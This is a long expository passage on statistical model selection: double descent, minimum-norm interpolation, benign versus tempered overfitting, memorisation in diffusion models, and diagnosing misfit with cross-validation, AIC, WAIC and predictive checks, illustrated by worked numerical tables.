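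The marginal likelihood still penalised complexity, but it was the complexity of the functions that the prior made likely. Rasmussen and Ghahramani varied the exponent in $1/d^\gamma$ for a model with $D=200$, which has 401 coefficients. Large exponents give smooth functions, and exponents below 1 give discontinuous ones. The marginal likelihood was highest near $\gamma = 3$, on the border of smoothness. The analyst therefore no longer chooses the number of waves, but must choose or estimate how fast their sizes fall off. In the exchange with MacKay, Gelman wrote that "bigger models need bigger prior distributions", and that until recently he hadn't thought seriously about how to construct them.

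### When the preference is wrong

The penalty $j^2$ worked well on the quartic because the true contributions fell with degree, from 1.0 to 0.02. Reversing them, so that the terms of degree one to four contribute 0.02, 0.06, 0.3 and 1.0, gives the following excess errors.

| Method | 12 points | 120 points |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, no penalty | 1.550 | 1.325 |
| Quartic, no penalty | 0.417 | 0.042 |
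| Quartic, penalty $j^2$ | 0.629 | 0.053 |
| Quartic, penalty $100j^2$ | 1.434 | 1.150 |

With twelve points, the penalty $j^2$ increases the quartic's prediction error by half, because it removes real signal from the strongest term. With 120 points, the same penalty does little harm, but one a hundred times stronger makes predictions almost as poor as leaving the terms out would. Even then, the model isn't misfit, since it contains the true curve, and with enough data even the strong penalty would stop mattering.

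Preferences for simplicity can also be wrong. Neural networks whose units use a standard function called ReLU tend to produce simple fits. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) found that, on some tasks, replacing ReLU with a function learned for that task improved predictions on new data. It concluded that simplicity is a good assumption on average, but not for every data set.

### Learning the strength of the preference

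Even a preference in the right direction can be too weak. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* describes a model that averages the scores of a small image-recognition network, GoogLeNet, and a large one, ViT. The model learned from the training images how much weight to give ViT, with a mild penalty on that weight. It matched the better network on two data sets. On a third, CIFAR-100, it classified 72.0% of test images correctly, compared with 75.2% for GoogLeNet alone. ViT probably fitted the training images well enough that the model gave it too much weight.

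An analyst can also choose the strength by maximising the marginal likelihood, as Rasmussen and Ghahramani did with the exponent. This works better for a few shared settings than for many separate ones. If every coefficient has its own prior variance $\tau_j^2$, the value that maximises the marginal likelihood is the squared estimate minus $s^2$, or zero if that is negative. A useless term has an estimate more than one standard error from zero 32% of the time, so nearly a third of the useless terms would stay in the model because their prior variances, like their coefficients, had been fitted to noise.

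The marginal likelihood can also rank models differently from how well they predict new data. In the table for a single coefficient, priors with standard deviations of 1 and 32 give posterior means of 0.46 and 0.50, so their predictions are nearly the same, but their marginal likelihoods differ by a factor of 27. The marginal likelihood measures how well the model predicts each observation from the earlier ones, including the first few, whose predictions depend most on the prior. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) shows that it can be negatively correlated with performance on new data, and that using it to tune a prior can cause either underfitting or overfitting. The paper's partial remedy is a *conditional* marginal likelihood, which uses some of the data to update the prior and scores only the predictions of the rest.

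Another option is to try several strengths of the preference for simplicity and compare their errors on held-out data. With 20,000 held-out cases and 100 million candidates of equal weight, the countable-hypothesis bound guarantees, with 99% probability, that the winner's true error rate exceeds its held-out error rate by at most 2.4 percentage points. (*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* uses a slightly looser version and gets 3.4.) With only 50 held-out cases and 25 candidate strengths, the limit is 25 percentage points even at 95% probability, so the analyst's prior knowledge of the problem matters more in small samples.

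## What happens when a model has more parameters than data?

A model with more coefficients than observations can usually fit its sample exactly, including the noise, which statisticians call *interpolation*. Large neural networks often interpolate their training data and still predict well. The break-even rule for least squares suggests that they should predict badly, because each coefficient adds $\sigma^2/n$ to the error and there are more than $n$ of them. These networks predict well even though they can memorise almost anything. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks to fit completely random labels.

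### The shortest exact fit

With $p$ coefficients and $n$ observations, where $p > n$, many lists of coefficients tie for an exact fit, as in the earlier example of the two identical sensors. The usual way to break the tie is to take the list with the smallest sum of squares, called the *minimum-norm* solution:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min\{\|b\|^2 : Xb = y\} = X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y.$$

Ridge regression approaches the minimum-norm solution as its penalty shrinks to zero. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) also proves that gradient descent converges to this solution if every coefficient starts at zero. Each step adds a combination of the rows of $X$, and the minimum-norm solution is the only exact fit that is itself such a combination. Gradient descent from zero therefore favors small coefficients even without a penalty.

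Suppose the outcome is always $3x_1 + x_2$, without noise, and the only observation has inputs $(1,2)$ and outcome 5. The coefficients $(5,0)$, $(0,2.5)$ and $(101,-48)$ all fit it exactly, but the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean length is $(1,2)$. This shortest fit recovers the part of the true coefficients $(3,1)$ that lies along the observed inputs and replaces the rest, $(2,-1)$, with zero. It therefore predicts 0 for a new case with inputs $(2,-1)$, where the true outcome is 5.

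The squared length of the lost part is half that of the true coefficients. If the inputs are random, uncorrelated and equally variable, the lost share averages $1 - n/p$, which is also one half here.

### Double descent

As an analyst adds inputs to a model while keeping the sample fixed, the error on new data at first follows the classical account, falling while the new inputs carry enough signal and then rising. When the number of inputs $p$ reaches the sample size $n$, only one list of coefficients fits the sample exactly, and it must fit the noise too, however extreme the coefficients become. The error peaks around this point, called the *interpolation threshold*. Beyond it, each added input allows more exact fits, so the smallest norm among them shrinks and the error falls again.

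Hastie and colleagues give a formula for the length of the fitted coefficient vector. For a correct model whose true coefficients have squared length 5 and whose noise variance is 1, the squared length of the fitted coefficients is about 14.5 with 1.1 parameters per observation, 3.5 with two, and 1.25 with five.

Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern *double descent* in 2019, but researchers had known of the peak for thirty years. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) credits Vallet and colleagues with demonstrating it in 1989, in classifiers trained by minimum-norm regression, and Opper and colleagues with an early theory of it. Vallet and colleagues plotted error against the number of observations instead of parameters. The peak appears either way because it depends mostly on the ratio of the two.

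More data usually reduces overfitting, but it can make predictions worse when a model has more parameters than data. Suppose 200 inputs capture eight ninths of a signal of size 5, and the noise variance is 1. By the formulas below, the minimum-norm fit has an excess error of about 4.3 with 100 observations, 15 with 180 and 2.1 with 400.

The location of the peak varies, and some methods have no peak. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) reports that peaks can occur where the sample size equals the number of inputs and where it equals the number of parameters. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) cites theory that rules out double descent on specific learning problems for a classifier closely related to the support vector machine.

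The pattern also seems to be rare in practice. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that we should no longer expect it once developers regularise appropriately, for instance by stopping training early. They think this may explain why studies that scale up language and image models generally don't find it.

### Four sources of error

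Hastie and colleagues' fourth theorem includes misfit explicitly, so it can show how misfit and overfitting behave on both sides of the threshold. The outcome is a weighted sum of many independent inputs with variance 1, plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The analyst observes only $p$ of the inputs. Let $S$ be the total signal (the sum of the squared weights), $u$ the share of it that belongs to omitted inputs, and $g = p/n$ the number of parameters per observation. As $n$ and $p$ grow with $g$ fixed, the excess error on new data approaches

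$$\underbrace{Su}_{\text{misfit bias}} + \underbrace{0}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{Su\,\frac{g}{1-g}}_{\text{variance from omitted inputs}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2\,\frac{g}{1-g}}_{\text{noise variance}} \qquad (g<1),$$

$$\underbrace{Su}_{\text{misfit bias}} + \underbrace{S(1-u)\Big(1-\frac1g\Big)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\frac{Su}{g-1}}_{\text{variance from omitted inputs}} + \underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{g-1}}_{\text{noise variance}} \qquad (g>1).$$

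The *misfit bias* is the signal that no choice of coefficients could capture, because it comes from inputs the analyst doesn't have. The *bias* is the signal that the observed inputs carry but the fit loses. It is zero when $g<1$. When $g>1$, the data determine the coefficients along only $n$ of the $p$ directions, and the minimum-norm rule sets them to zero along the rest, so the fit loses a share $1 - 1/g$ of the available signal, as in the example with one observation.

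The *noise variance* is the error from fitting noise in the readings. The *variance from omitted inputs* has the same form because the signal from those inputs acts like extra noise when inputs are random, as in the earlier five-input example.

Suppose the signal is 5, the noise variance is 1 and the omitted share is $u = (1+g)^{-2}$, so larger models omit less. Always predicting zero would give an excess error of 5.

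| Parameters per observation | Misfit bias | Bias | Variance from omitted inputs | Noise variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.47 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 4.59 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 0 | 2.22 | 1.00 | 5.44 |
| 0.9 | 1.39 | 0 | 12.47 | 9.00 | 22.9 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.22 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 4.33 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 3.13 | 0.16 | 0.50 | **4.09** |
| 5 | 0.14 | 3.89 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 4.31 |

In the smallest model, misfit bias makes up about three quarters of the error. Adding inputs lowers this bias, and the total error reaches a first minimum of about 4.59 at $g = 0.21$. Beyond that point, the two variance terms together grow faster than misfit bias falls. At $g = 0.9$, the omitted inputs contribute only 1.39 through misfit bias but 12.47 through variance, which is more than the noise contributes.

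Past the threshold, the variance terms fall quickly and misfit bias keeps falling, so for a while a larger model reduces both. But a separate bias term grows with every added input, and after a second minimum at about $g = 2.75$, its growth outweighs the reductions in variance and misfit bias. As the number of inputs grows without limit, the fitted coefficients become so small that the model predicts almost zero everywhere, and the error returns to 5.

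In this example the second minimum is lower than the first, but even the better model's error is only 18% lower than that of predicting zero. The first minimum can be lower if the omitted share falls faster, as $(1+g)^{-5}$, so that a few inputs carry most of the signal. The best small model then has an error of 2.2, at about 0.4 parameters per observation, and the best interpolating model has an error of 3.5. Hastie and colleagues also show that if the signal is no larger than the noise, the minimum-norm fit past the threshold always does worse than predicting zero.

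### Does the curve fold back into a U?

Double descent seems to contradict the classical U-shaped curve, in which error falls and then rises with complexity. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that this apparent contradiction comes from measuring complexity by the number of parameters.

The simplest example is a decision tree, which sorts cases into groups called leaves and predicts the average outcome in each. Belkin and colleagues had added leaves until the tree could grow no further, then added parameters by averaging more and more trees. Curth and colleagues repeated this on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and also varied the numbers of leaves and trees separately. As they added leaves, the error either followed a U-shaped curve or fell and levelled off, while adding trees lowered it without any later rise. The second descent began exactly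 where the experimenters switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and switching earlier could move the peak or remove it.

Linear regression has a similar switch, though it is harder to see. The minimum-norm fit is equivalent to finding $n$ directions in the input data without using the outcomes, then running ordinary least squares on those directions. Once $p$ exceeds $n$, extra inputs no longer add fitted coefficients and only change the $n$ directions. In the experiments, these changes improved the directions. Curth and colleagues produced several peaks in one curve by alternating between adding directions and adding inputs.

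They then proposed a measure of complexity that covers all these methods. Each one predicts the outcome at a new input $x_0$ as a weighted sum of the training outcomes, $\sum_i s_i(x_0)\,y_i$. The *effective number of parameters* is

$$p_{\text{eff}} = n \times \text{average over new inputs of } \sum_i s_i(x_0)^2.$$

A method that averages the five nearest of 100 training points gives each a weight of 1/5, so it has $100 \times 5 \times (1/5)^2 = 20$ effective parameters. Least squares has $p$ effective parameters at the training inputs and more at new inputs. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the effective number of parameters at new inputs, the double descent curves became U-shaped.

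The theorem's example allows a check. With 100 observations, the effective number at new inputs is $100g/(1-g)$ below the threshold and $100/(g-1)$ above it.

| Effective number of parameters | Fewer inputs than observations | More inputs than observations |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 inputs, error 4.59 | 500 inputs, error 4.31 |
| 100 | 50 inputs, error 5.44 | 200 inputs, error 4.33 |

The curve does fold back, but into two U-shaped curves, with the one for larger models below the other. They differ because the effective number of parameters measures sensitivity to noise but not misfit. This number is also proportional to the noise variance by definition, so error is expected to rise with it wherever variance dominates. The measure explains why adding parameters can reduce overfitting, but an analyst also needs a separate estimate of misfit to choose a model's size.

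Curth and colleagues also explain why statisticians could overlook the second descent. Classical theory usually measured error on new readings at the old inputs. An interpolating model always predicts the old reading at those inputs, so its excess error is $\sigma^2$ however many parameters it has.

In *Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning*, Comesaña Cimadevila (2025) tested the same idea on tuberculosis genomes, predicting which of 500 bacterial samples resisted the drug isoniazid. With a single tree, the mean squared error fell from 0.137 with 2 leaves to 0.107 with 20, then rose to 0.194 with 500. With 100 leaves per tree, the error fell from 0.136 for one tree to 0.097 for fifty. Double descent appeared only when Comesaña Cimadevila increased the number of leaves first and then the number of trees.

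This agrees with Curth and colleagues, but the evidence is weak. The error of a single 500-leaf tree is 0.145 in one part of the study and 0.194 in another. The data table also has 765,413 rows, apparently one per mutation, so it is unclear what counts as an observation and where the interpolation threshold should lie.

For neural networks, Wilson offers another explanation. When many parameter settings fit the data perfectly, they all have the same training error. As the network grows, *flat* solutions, whose error barely changes when the parameters move a little, occupy more of the parameter space, so training is more likely to find one. Wilson links this to another kind of effective dimension, based on how sharply the training error curves around the solution. Curth and colleagues object that such a measure can't explain double descent in linear regression, because it doesn't decrease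 once $p > n$. They leave open whether their own account extends to deep networks.

### Harmless, moderate and severe overfitting

An interpolating model fits the noise in its sample, but how much this harms predictions varies. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) sorts methods by how their prediction error changes as the sample grows. Overfitting is *benign* if the error approaches the best possible value, *tempered* if it settles at a higher value, and *catastrophic* if it grows without limit or, in classification, reaches the level of random guessing.

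Suppose someone flips 10% of the labels in a data set with two clearly separated classes. A method that copies the label of the nearest training point will misclassify about 10% of new cases however much data it has, so its overfitting is tempered. But some weighted averages give a training point a weight that grows without limit as the new input approaches it. Their fitted curve reaches each wrong label in a narrow spike and stays close to the truth elsewhere, and with enough data the spikes affect almost no new cases. Standard neural networks trained until they fit every training label exactly usually show tempered overfitting.

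*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) describes the same distinction in terms of information. Flipping 10% of labels at random adds about 0.47 bits of noise per label, so any model that reproduces 1,000 such labels has to store about 470 bits of noise. Benign and tempered methods store the same amount but differ in how much of it affects predictions at new inputs, a difference that no test on the training data can reveal.

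In the theorem's example, the error settles at a constant, such as 4.09, for any fixed ratio of parameters to observations other than one, so overfitting is tempered. At a ratio of one, the error has no limit.

### An exact fit to the wrong target

Interpolation does serious harm in image generators called *diffusion models*, even though their training is a regression with squared error, for which one might expect double descent and harmless interpolation. Developers add random noise to real images and train a network to predict the noise. The network in effect learns the *score*, the direction from any noisy image towards more probable ones, and the generator follows these directions from pure noise to a new image.

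Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026) prove in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* that a diffusion model can't both overfit and generalise well unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

*Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) explains how diffusion models memorise their training images. Training reuses each image with different noise, about 2,000 times in some standard setups. A network that predicts the noise well across all these copies has to point every noisy image back towards the training images. It has then learned the score of the training set instead of that of the true process, so the generator reproduces training images.

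They derived exact error curves for a simplified network with $p$ random features, trained on $n$ samples with $m$ noisy copies of each. The error on new data starts to rise at about $p = n$, peaks at $p = nm$ and then falls to a plateau. With one copy per sample, as in ordinary regression, the plateau is below the first minimum, so the largest networks predict best. With several copies, the plateau is above the first minimum, and this is already visible at $m = 2$. Past the peak, variance falls as it does in regression, but bias continues to rise. The bias comes from training towards the wrong target rather than from misfit, since larger networks can represent the true score better than small ones.

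Urfin and colleagues found a similar pattern in image networks with between 29,000 and 240 million parameters, trained on small greyscale photographs of faces. They used only one data set, and their networks were much smaller than current commercial ones.

### What good regularisation leaves of the trade-off

The minimum-norm fit matches every reading exactly, as though the data had no noise. Hastie and colleagues show that in their setting, with independent inputs, the best ridge penalty always predicts better than the minimum-norm fit. Leave-one-out cross-validation finds that penalty in large samples. Applying Hastie and colleagues' formula for the best penalty to the example above gives the following errors. Estimation error here means all of the error except misfit bias.

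| Parameters per observation | Misfit bias | Estimation cost, no penalty | Estimation cost, best penalty | Total, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.47 | 1.12 | 0.61 | 4.08 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 3.22 | 1.24 | 3.46 |
| 0.9 | 1.39 | 21.47 | 1.86 | **3.24** |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.78 | 2.98 | 3.54 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 3.78 | 3.55 | 3.86 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 4.17 | 4.10 | 4.24 |

With the penalty, the peak disappears, and the best model has about as many parameters as observations, the size that was worst without the penalty. The classical tradeoff also returns, with misfit falling and overfitting rising from each row to the next.

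Without a penalty, misfit and overfitting fall together only between the interpolation threshold and about 2.4 parameters per observation, and this improvement is a decline from the error peak at the threshold. In the largest models, most of the estimation error comes from losing signal rather than fitting noise. When inputs far outnumber observations, the data can't show which inputs matter, so the fit spreads the signal across all of them.

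The best penalty in this example is the one a Bayesian would use if they knew the noise level and their prior had the right spread. The peak can therefore be read as the result of a badly matched prior. Polson and Sokolov likewise attribute double descent in Bayesian models to the prior on the coefficients. They conclude that double descent doesn't conflict with Occam's razor.

Their illustration, however, fits minimum-norm polynomials to 20 noisy points from a sine curve. The error was lowest at about degree 5, peaked near degree 20 and fell again beyond degree 30. They suggest that an analyst can therefore skip model selection and "get a good model for free". But they support this by comparing degree 50 with the peak. An analyst who skips model selection gives up the lower error at degree 5.

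In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) make a better case for large models by arguing that these need less careful tuning. They fitted polynomials of many degrees to three target functions, scaling the features so that high-degree terms needed larger coefficients and the minimum-norm rule kept those terms small. Below the threshold, good predictions required a careful choice of degree. Above it, any sufficiently high degree worked well, and predictions were much less sensitive to the strength of the preference for low degrees than they had been to the degree below the threshold. Lavie, Levi and Kahn consider this robustness decisive for a language model that its developers can afford to train only once.

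The trade-off between misfit and overfitting can also disappear when the inputs carry overlapping information. Hastie and colleagues analysed a case where each input is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden variables, which determine the outcome. With 20 hidden variables, 400 inputs miss 4.8% of the signal and 4,000 miss 0.5%. Extra inputs also help average out the measurement errors, so they don't dilute the signal the way independent inputs do. Past the threshold, the error keeps falling as the model grows. In very large models the best ridge penalty is close to zero, even when the outcomes are noisy, because the measurement errors in the inputs already act as a ridge penalty.

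Diffusion models also benefit from size, but they still need explicit regularisation to do so. When Urfin and colleagues stopped training at the best moment, the error on new images fell steadily as the networks grew, and large networks stopped early did better than small ones trained to the end. A separate measure of image quality still showed a double descent. Urfin and colleagues suspect this happened because they chose the stopping time by prediction error rather than image quality.

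## How can data reveal which failure is at work?

In the worked examples we knew the true process, so we could calculate how much of the error came from misfit and how much from overfitting. An analyst with real data sees only the errors. The usual remedy for misfit is a richer model, while the remedies for overfitting are more data, a smaller model or a stronger penalty, so a wrong diagnosis can make the predictions worse.

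### What the errors look like

The simplest evidence is the error on the fitted points, the error on new points, and how the two change as the sample grows. The table below illustrates this with values calculated from the earlier least-squares formulas rather than measured in an experiment. The calculations assume a noise variance of 1 and new readings at the same inputs. If the model has $k$ coefficients and leaves out signal with mean square $b$, the average squared error is $1 + b - k/n$ on the fitted points and $1 + b + k/n$ on new readings.

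The misfit case is a constant fitted to the earlier quartic curve, so $b = 1.38$. The overfitting case is a quartic fitted to flat data. The last case is a quartic fitted to a curve with a jump that it can't reproduce, and I set the left-out signal at 0.5. Each cell gives the error on the fitted data, then the error on new data.

| Observations | Misfit | Overfitting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.30, 2.46 | 0.58, 1.42 | 1.08, 1.92 |
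| 24 | 2.34, 2.42 | 0.79, 1.21 | 1.29, 1.71 |
| 120 | 2.37, 2.39 | 0.96, 1.04 | 1.46, 1.54 |
| 1,200 | 2.38, 2.38 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.50, 1.50 |

When a model overfits, its training error starts well below its test error. As the training set grows, training error rises and test error falls until they meet at the noise variance. When a model is misfit, the gap between the two errors is small from the start, and both level off above the noise variance.

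The analyst usually doesn't know the noise variance. If the process were flat with noise variance 2.38, the constant model would be exactly right, yet its training and test errors would be 2.18 and 2.58 at 12 observations and 2.36 and 2.40 at 120, almost the same as in the misfit column. Two levelled-off curves therefore show that more data won't help this model, but not that a better model exists.

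Repeated readings at the same input can reveal which failure is at work. Two such readings differ only through noise, so half their average squared difference estimates the noise variance whatever the shape of the curve. Without repeats, the analyst can fit a richer model and check whether it has a lower error on new readings. With 120 observations, the quartic's error on new readings from the curved process is 1.04, compared with 2.39 for the constant.

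### Scoring predictions on unused data

An analyst can estimate a model's error on new data by setting some observations aside, fitting the model to the rest (the *training* data) and scoring its predictions on the *held-out* part. The score is an unbiased estimate of that fit's error. But the analyst will normally use a model fitted to all the data, which is less affected by noise than the fit to the smaller training set.

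*Cross-validation* wastes less data than a single held-out set. The analyst divides the data into $K$ parts, leaves out each part in turn, fits the model to the others and scores its predictions for the part left out. With $K = n$ this is leave-one-out cross-validation. Vehtari and Ojanen (2012) point out in *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison* that some bias remains, because every training set is smaller than the full sample. The training sets also differ from the full sample and from each other, which adds variance.

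All of this assumes that the left-out points resemble new cases. In the blog post *I am the supercargo* (2018), the statistician Dan Simpson warns that leave-one-out can fail "catastrophically and silently" when observations depend on one another. In an hourly temperature series, for example, neighbouring readings nearly determine a missing one, so even a model that has only memorised the series can score well. Simpson recommends leaving out all future observations for time series, large regions for maps, and entire groups for grouped data. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on approving updates to clinical models, lists the same faults as forms of *data leakage*, for example when rows from one patient appear on both sides of the split.

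### Correcting the in-sample score

An analyst can also fit the model once, score it on the same data, and subtract an estimate of how much that score overstates the model's performance on new data. The best-known correction, Akaike's information criterion (AIC), subtracts one unit of total log score for each parameter. A sketch of the reason, for a model with a single parameter, uses three quantities from the earlier discussion of maximum likelihood: the curvature $I$ of the expected log score, the variance $J$ of its slope, and the closest member $\theta^*$.

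1. Near its peak, the total log score on the fitted data is roughly a parabola. The estimate $\hat\theta$ therefore beats $\theta^*$ on these data by about $\tfrac12 nI(\hat\theta - \theta^*)^2$.
2. On $n$ new observations, $\theta^*$ has the best expected score, and $\hat\theta$ falls short of it by about the same amount.
3. The sample doesn't affect $\theta^*$, whose expected score is the same on old and new data. The total drop for $\hat\theta$ from old data to new is therefore about $nI(\hat\theta - \theta^*)^2$.
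4. The variance of $\hat\theta$ is about $J/(nI^2)$, so the drop averages $J/I$.

With several parameters the average drop is $\mathrm{Tr}(I^{-1}J)$. If the model contains the true process, $J = I$ and the trace is the number of parameters $p$, which gives

$$\text{AIC score} = \sum_{i=1}^n \log p_{\hat\theta}(y_i) - p.$$

(Software usually multiplies this by −2, so that lower values are better.)

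The approximation is poor in small samples. For the quartic fitted to twelve points, $p$ is 6, counting the noise level, but the exact average drop at the old inputs is 14.4. On flat data, AIC would select the quartic over the constant in 26% of samples. The usual small-sample correction replaces $p$ with $np/(n-p-1)$, which equals 14.4 here, and reduces the rate of wrong choices to 0.4%.

Takeuchi's 1976 criterion allows for misfit because it keeps the trace instead of replacing it with $p$. Vehtari and Ojanen report that analysts seldom use it, because estimates of the two $p \times p$ matrices are unstable, and the cruder AIC often does better. Leave-one-out cross-validation needs neither matrix, and Mervyn Stone showed heuristically in 1977 that, for maximum likelihood, it is equivalent to Takeuchi's criterion in large samples.

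For a posterior predictive distribution, the widely applicable information criterion, or WAIC, is

$$\text{WAIC score} = \sum_{i=1}^n \log p(y_i \mid y) - \sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Var}_{\theta \mid y}\big[\log p_\theta(y_i)\big].$$

WAIC's correction is large when plausible members of the model family assign different probabilities to the observations. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (Piironen and Vehtari, 2015) credits Sumio Watanabe with proving that WAIC and Bayesian leave-one-out agree in large samples, even for models in which many parameter values are equally close to the truth. Takeuchi's and Akaike's derivations fail for such models because they assume the likelihood has a single peak.

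The earlier normal model with an assumed variance of 1 shows how these corrections respond to misfit. The table gives the average amount each method subtracts for twelve readings and the amount it should subtract.

| Quantity | True variance 1 | True variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 1 | 1 |
| Takeuchi, with $I$ and $J$ known | 1 | 4 |
| Actual drop, plug-in prediction | 1 | 4 |
| WAIC | 0.96 | 3.71 |
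| Actual drop, posterior predictive | 0.92 | 3.69 |

WAIC accounts for the misfit because readings far from the mean make the log density vary more across the posterior. It measures how well the model predicts but doesn't improve the predictions.

In regression, AIC and WAIC estimate performance at the observed inputs. Vehtari and Ojanen warn that these estimates can be optimistic when new cases have different inputs, where the estimation error is larger.

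### Betancourt's simulations

Betancourt tested several of these estimates on the two opening twelve-point examples, the constant fitted to quartic data and the quartic fitted to flat data. He generated many data sets from each true process and compared the estimates with the exact predictive score of each fit. The held-out method used six points for fitting, the fewest that give the quartic a finite maximum likelihood fit, and six for scoring. Cross-validation used six folds of two points, so each fit used ten points.

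In both examples the estimates were noisy and substantially biased. The held-out estimate was particularly bad when the quartic overfitted, because five coefficients fitted to six points leave only one dimension of noise for the residuals. In half of all samples, the estimated noise variance is below 8% of the true value. It can fall arbitrarily close to zero, so the plug-in prediction's expected loss in log score is infinite. The expected loss at the old inputs is 1.55 per reading for a fit to ten points and 0.86 for a fit to all twelve, so even six-fold cross-validation, which fits ten points at a time, evaluates a much worse model than the one the analyst will use.

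The noise is a separate problem. Even the true process's total log score on twelve fresh Gaussian readings would vary with a standard deviation of about 2.4. By the earlier figures, the averaged quartic is worse than the averaged constant by only about 1.8 in total. Scoring two models on the same points cancels some of the noise, but Betancourt thought that any significant cancellation would be a matter of luck.

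He found similar trouble with Bayesian predictions. The prior predictive distribution averages over the prior alone and doesn't use the data, so its score on the data (the log marginal likelihood) is an unbiased estimate of predictive performance. In the misfit example these estimates were "not terrible", but they were far too imprecise to separate models that predict about equally well. He concluded that choosing one model above all others from such scores is "somewhat precarious".

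The simulations use only twelve points, which is a severe test, and cover only two pairs of model and truth. With 1,200 observations, leaving out a few points would cause negligible bias.

### Predictive checks

Unlike scores, which rank models against each other, a *posterior predictive check* tests whether data simulated from a single model resemble the observed data. The analyst draws parameter values from the posterior, uses them to simulate a data set of the same size as the observed one, and repeats this many times. The analyst then chooses a statistic $T$, such as the largest value, and computes the posterior predictive p-value, which is the share of simulated data sets whose $T$ is at least as large as the observed $T$. A p-value near 0 or 1 suggests misfit.

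The result of the check depends heavily on the statistic $T$. Suppose the normal model with assumed variance 1 is fitted to twelve readings whose sample variance is 4. If $T$ is the sample variance, the p-value is below one in 10,000, so the check exposes the misfit. If $T$ is the sample mean, the p-value is exactly 0.5 whatever the data, because the simulations from the posterior are centred on the observed mean.

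The p-values are generally conservative, meaning they indicate misfit too rarely, because the analyst uses the same data to fit the model and to judge it. An overfitted model can pass easily, since its simulations reproduce the noise. Checks are therefore useful alongside held-out scores. A failed check suggests misfit, while a model that passes but predicts new data far worse than old data is probably overfitting. Neither inference is certain, because a model can pass despite misfit if the analyst hasn't chosen a statistic that reveals it.

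Averaging over the posterior can also hide a failure. *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (Cademartori, 2023) gives an example with two readings, −10 and 10. The model assumes that both come from one bell-shaped distribution (a Student's $t$ with scale 1) whose centre may lie anywhere between −15 and 15. No centre can explain both readings, so the posterior has one peak near −9.5 and another near 9.5. The probability of a second reading of 10 or more is about a third around the right-hand peak and almost zero around the left-hand peak. The average is 0.165, too large to suggest a misfit, and by symmetry the check for the reading of −10 gives the same value.

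Cademartori's remedy is to plot the p-values for each posterior draw instead of averaging them. Other remedies include scoring the model on held-out data and repeating the whole analysis on simulated data sets to learn which p-values are usual for a correct model.

### Picking the best of many candidates

A cross-validation score is a noisy measurement. If an analyst scores many candidate models and keeps the one with the highest score, noise has probably raised that score. Suppose all the candidates are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation $s$. The winner's score then exceeds its true value by $0.56s$ on average with two candidates, $1.5s$ with ten, $2.5s$ with 100 and $3.2s$ with 1,000. In practice, candidates often share much of their error, which makes the excess smaller.

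Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, argued that statisticians had paid too much attention to whether a selection criterion is unbiased, and that low variance is at least as important. A noisy criterion lets the analyst overfit the choice of model as well as its coefficients. Noise can change the order of the candidates, whereas a bias that is the same for all of them does not. The same problem arises when analysts choose the strength of a penalty by cross-validation, since each strength is in effect a candidate.

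Selecting the best-scoring model makes its score too optimistic and can lead the analyst to a worse model. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) measures these effects separately. The optimism is the difference between the winner's leave-one-out score and its score on test data, and the overfitting is the difference between the winner's test score and the best test score among the candidates. The paper found that the optimism was negligible with two candidates but sometimes grew quickly as candidates were added, and it proposed a way to estimate the optimism from the spread of the scores.

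Correcting the score doesn't recover the better model, and neither does *nested cross-validation*, in which the analyst repeats the entire selection inside each training set and scores the result on data not used in the selection. *BRIDGE* notes that this estimates the performance of the selection procedure rather than of the particular model that someone will use.

Vehtari and Ojanen suggest building one rich reference model, checking it thoroughly, and using its predictions as a stand-in for the true process when comparing smaller models. This makes the comparison much less noisy, but any misfit in the reference model biases it by an unknown amount.

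### When the truth isn't on the list

Some statisticians want a selection rule to be *consistent*, meaning that if the true model is among the candidates, the rule will select it given enough data. Leave-one-out is not consistent. Simpson's example compares a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and one with mean $\mu + \beta x$, when the true $\beta$ is zero. As data accumulate, the larger model's estimate of $\beta$ shrinks towards zero and the two models make nearly the same predictions, so a predictive score barely distinguishes them. By the AIC approximation, leave-one-out selects the larger model in about 16% of samples, however large the samples are. With enough data, the marginal likelihood selects the smaller one.

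Quentin Gronau and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers raised this as a limitation in 2018. Aki Vehtari replied in the blog post *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* (2018). He accepted the mathematics but objected that their argument assumes the true model is among the candidates, which he considers rare. When the true model is not among them, a consistent rule eventually gives a weight of 1 to the closest candidate, which "can still be arbitrarily far from truth".

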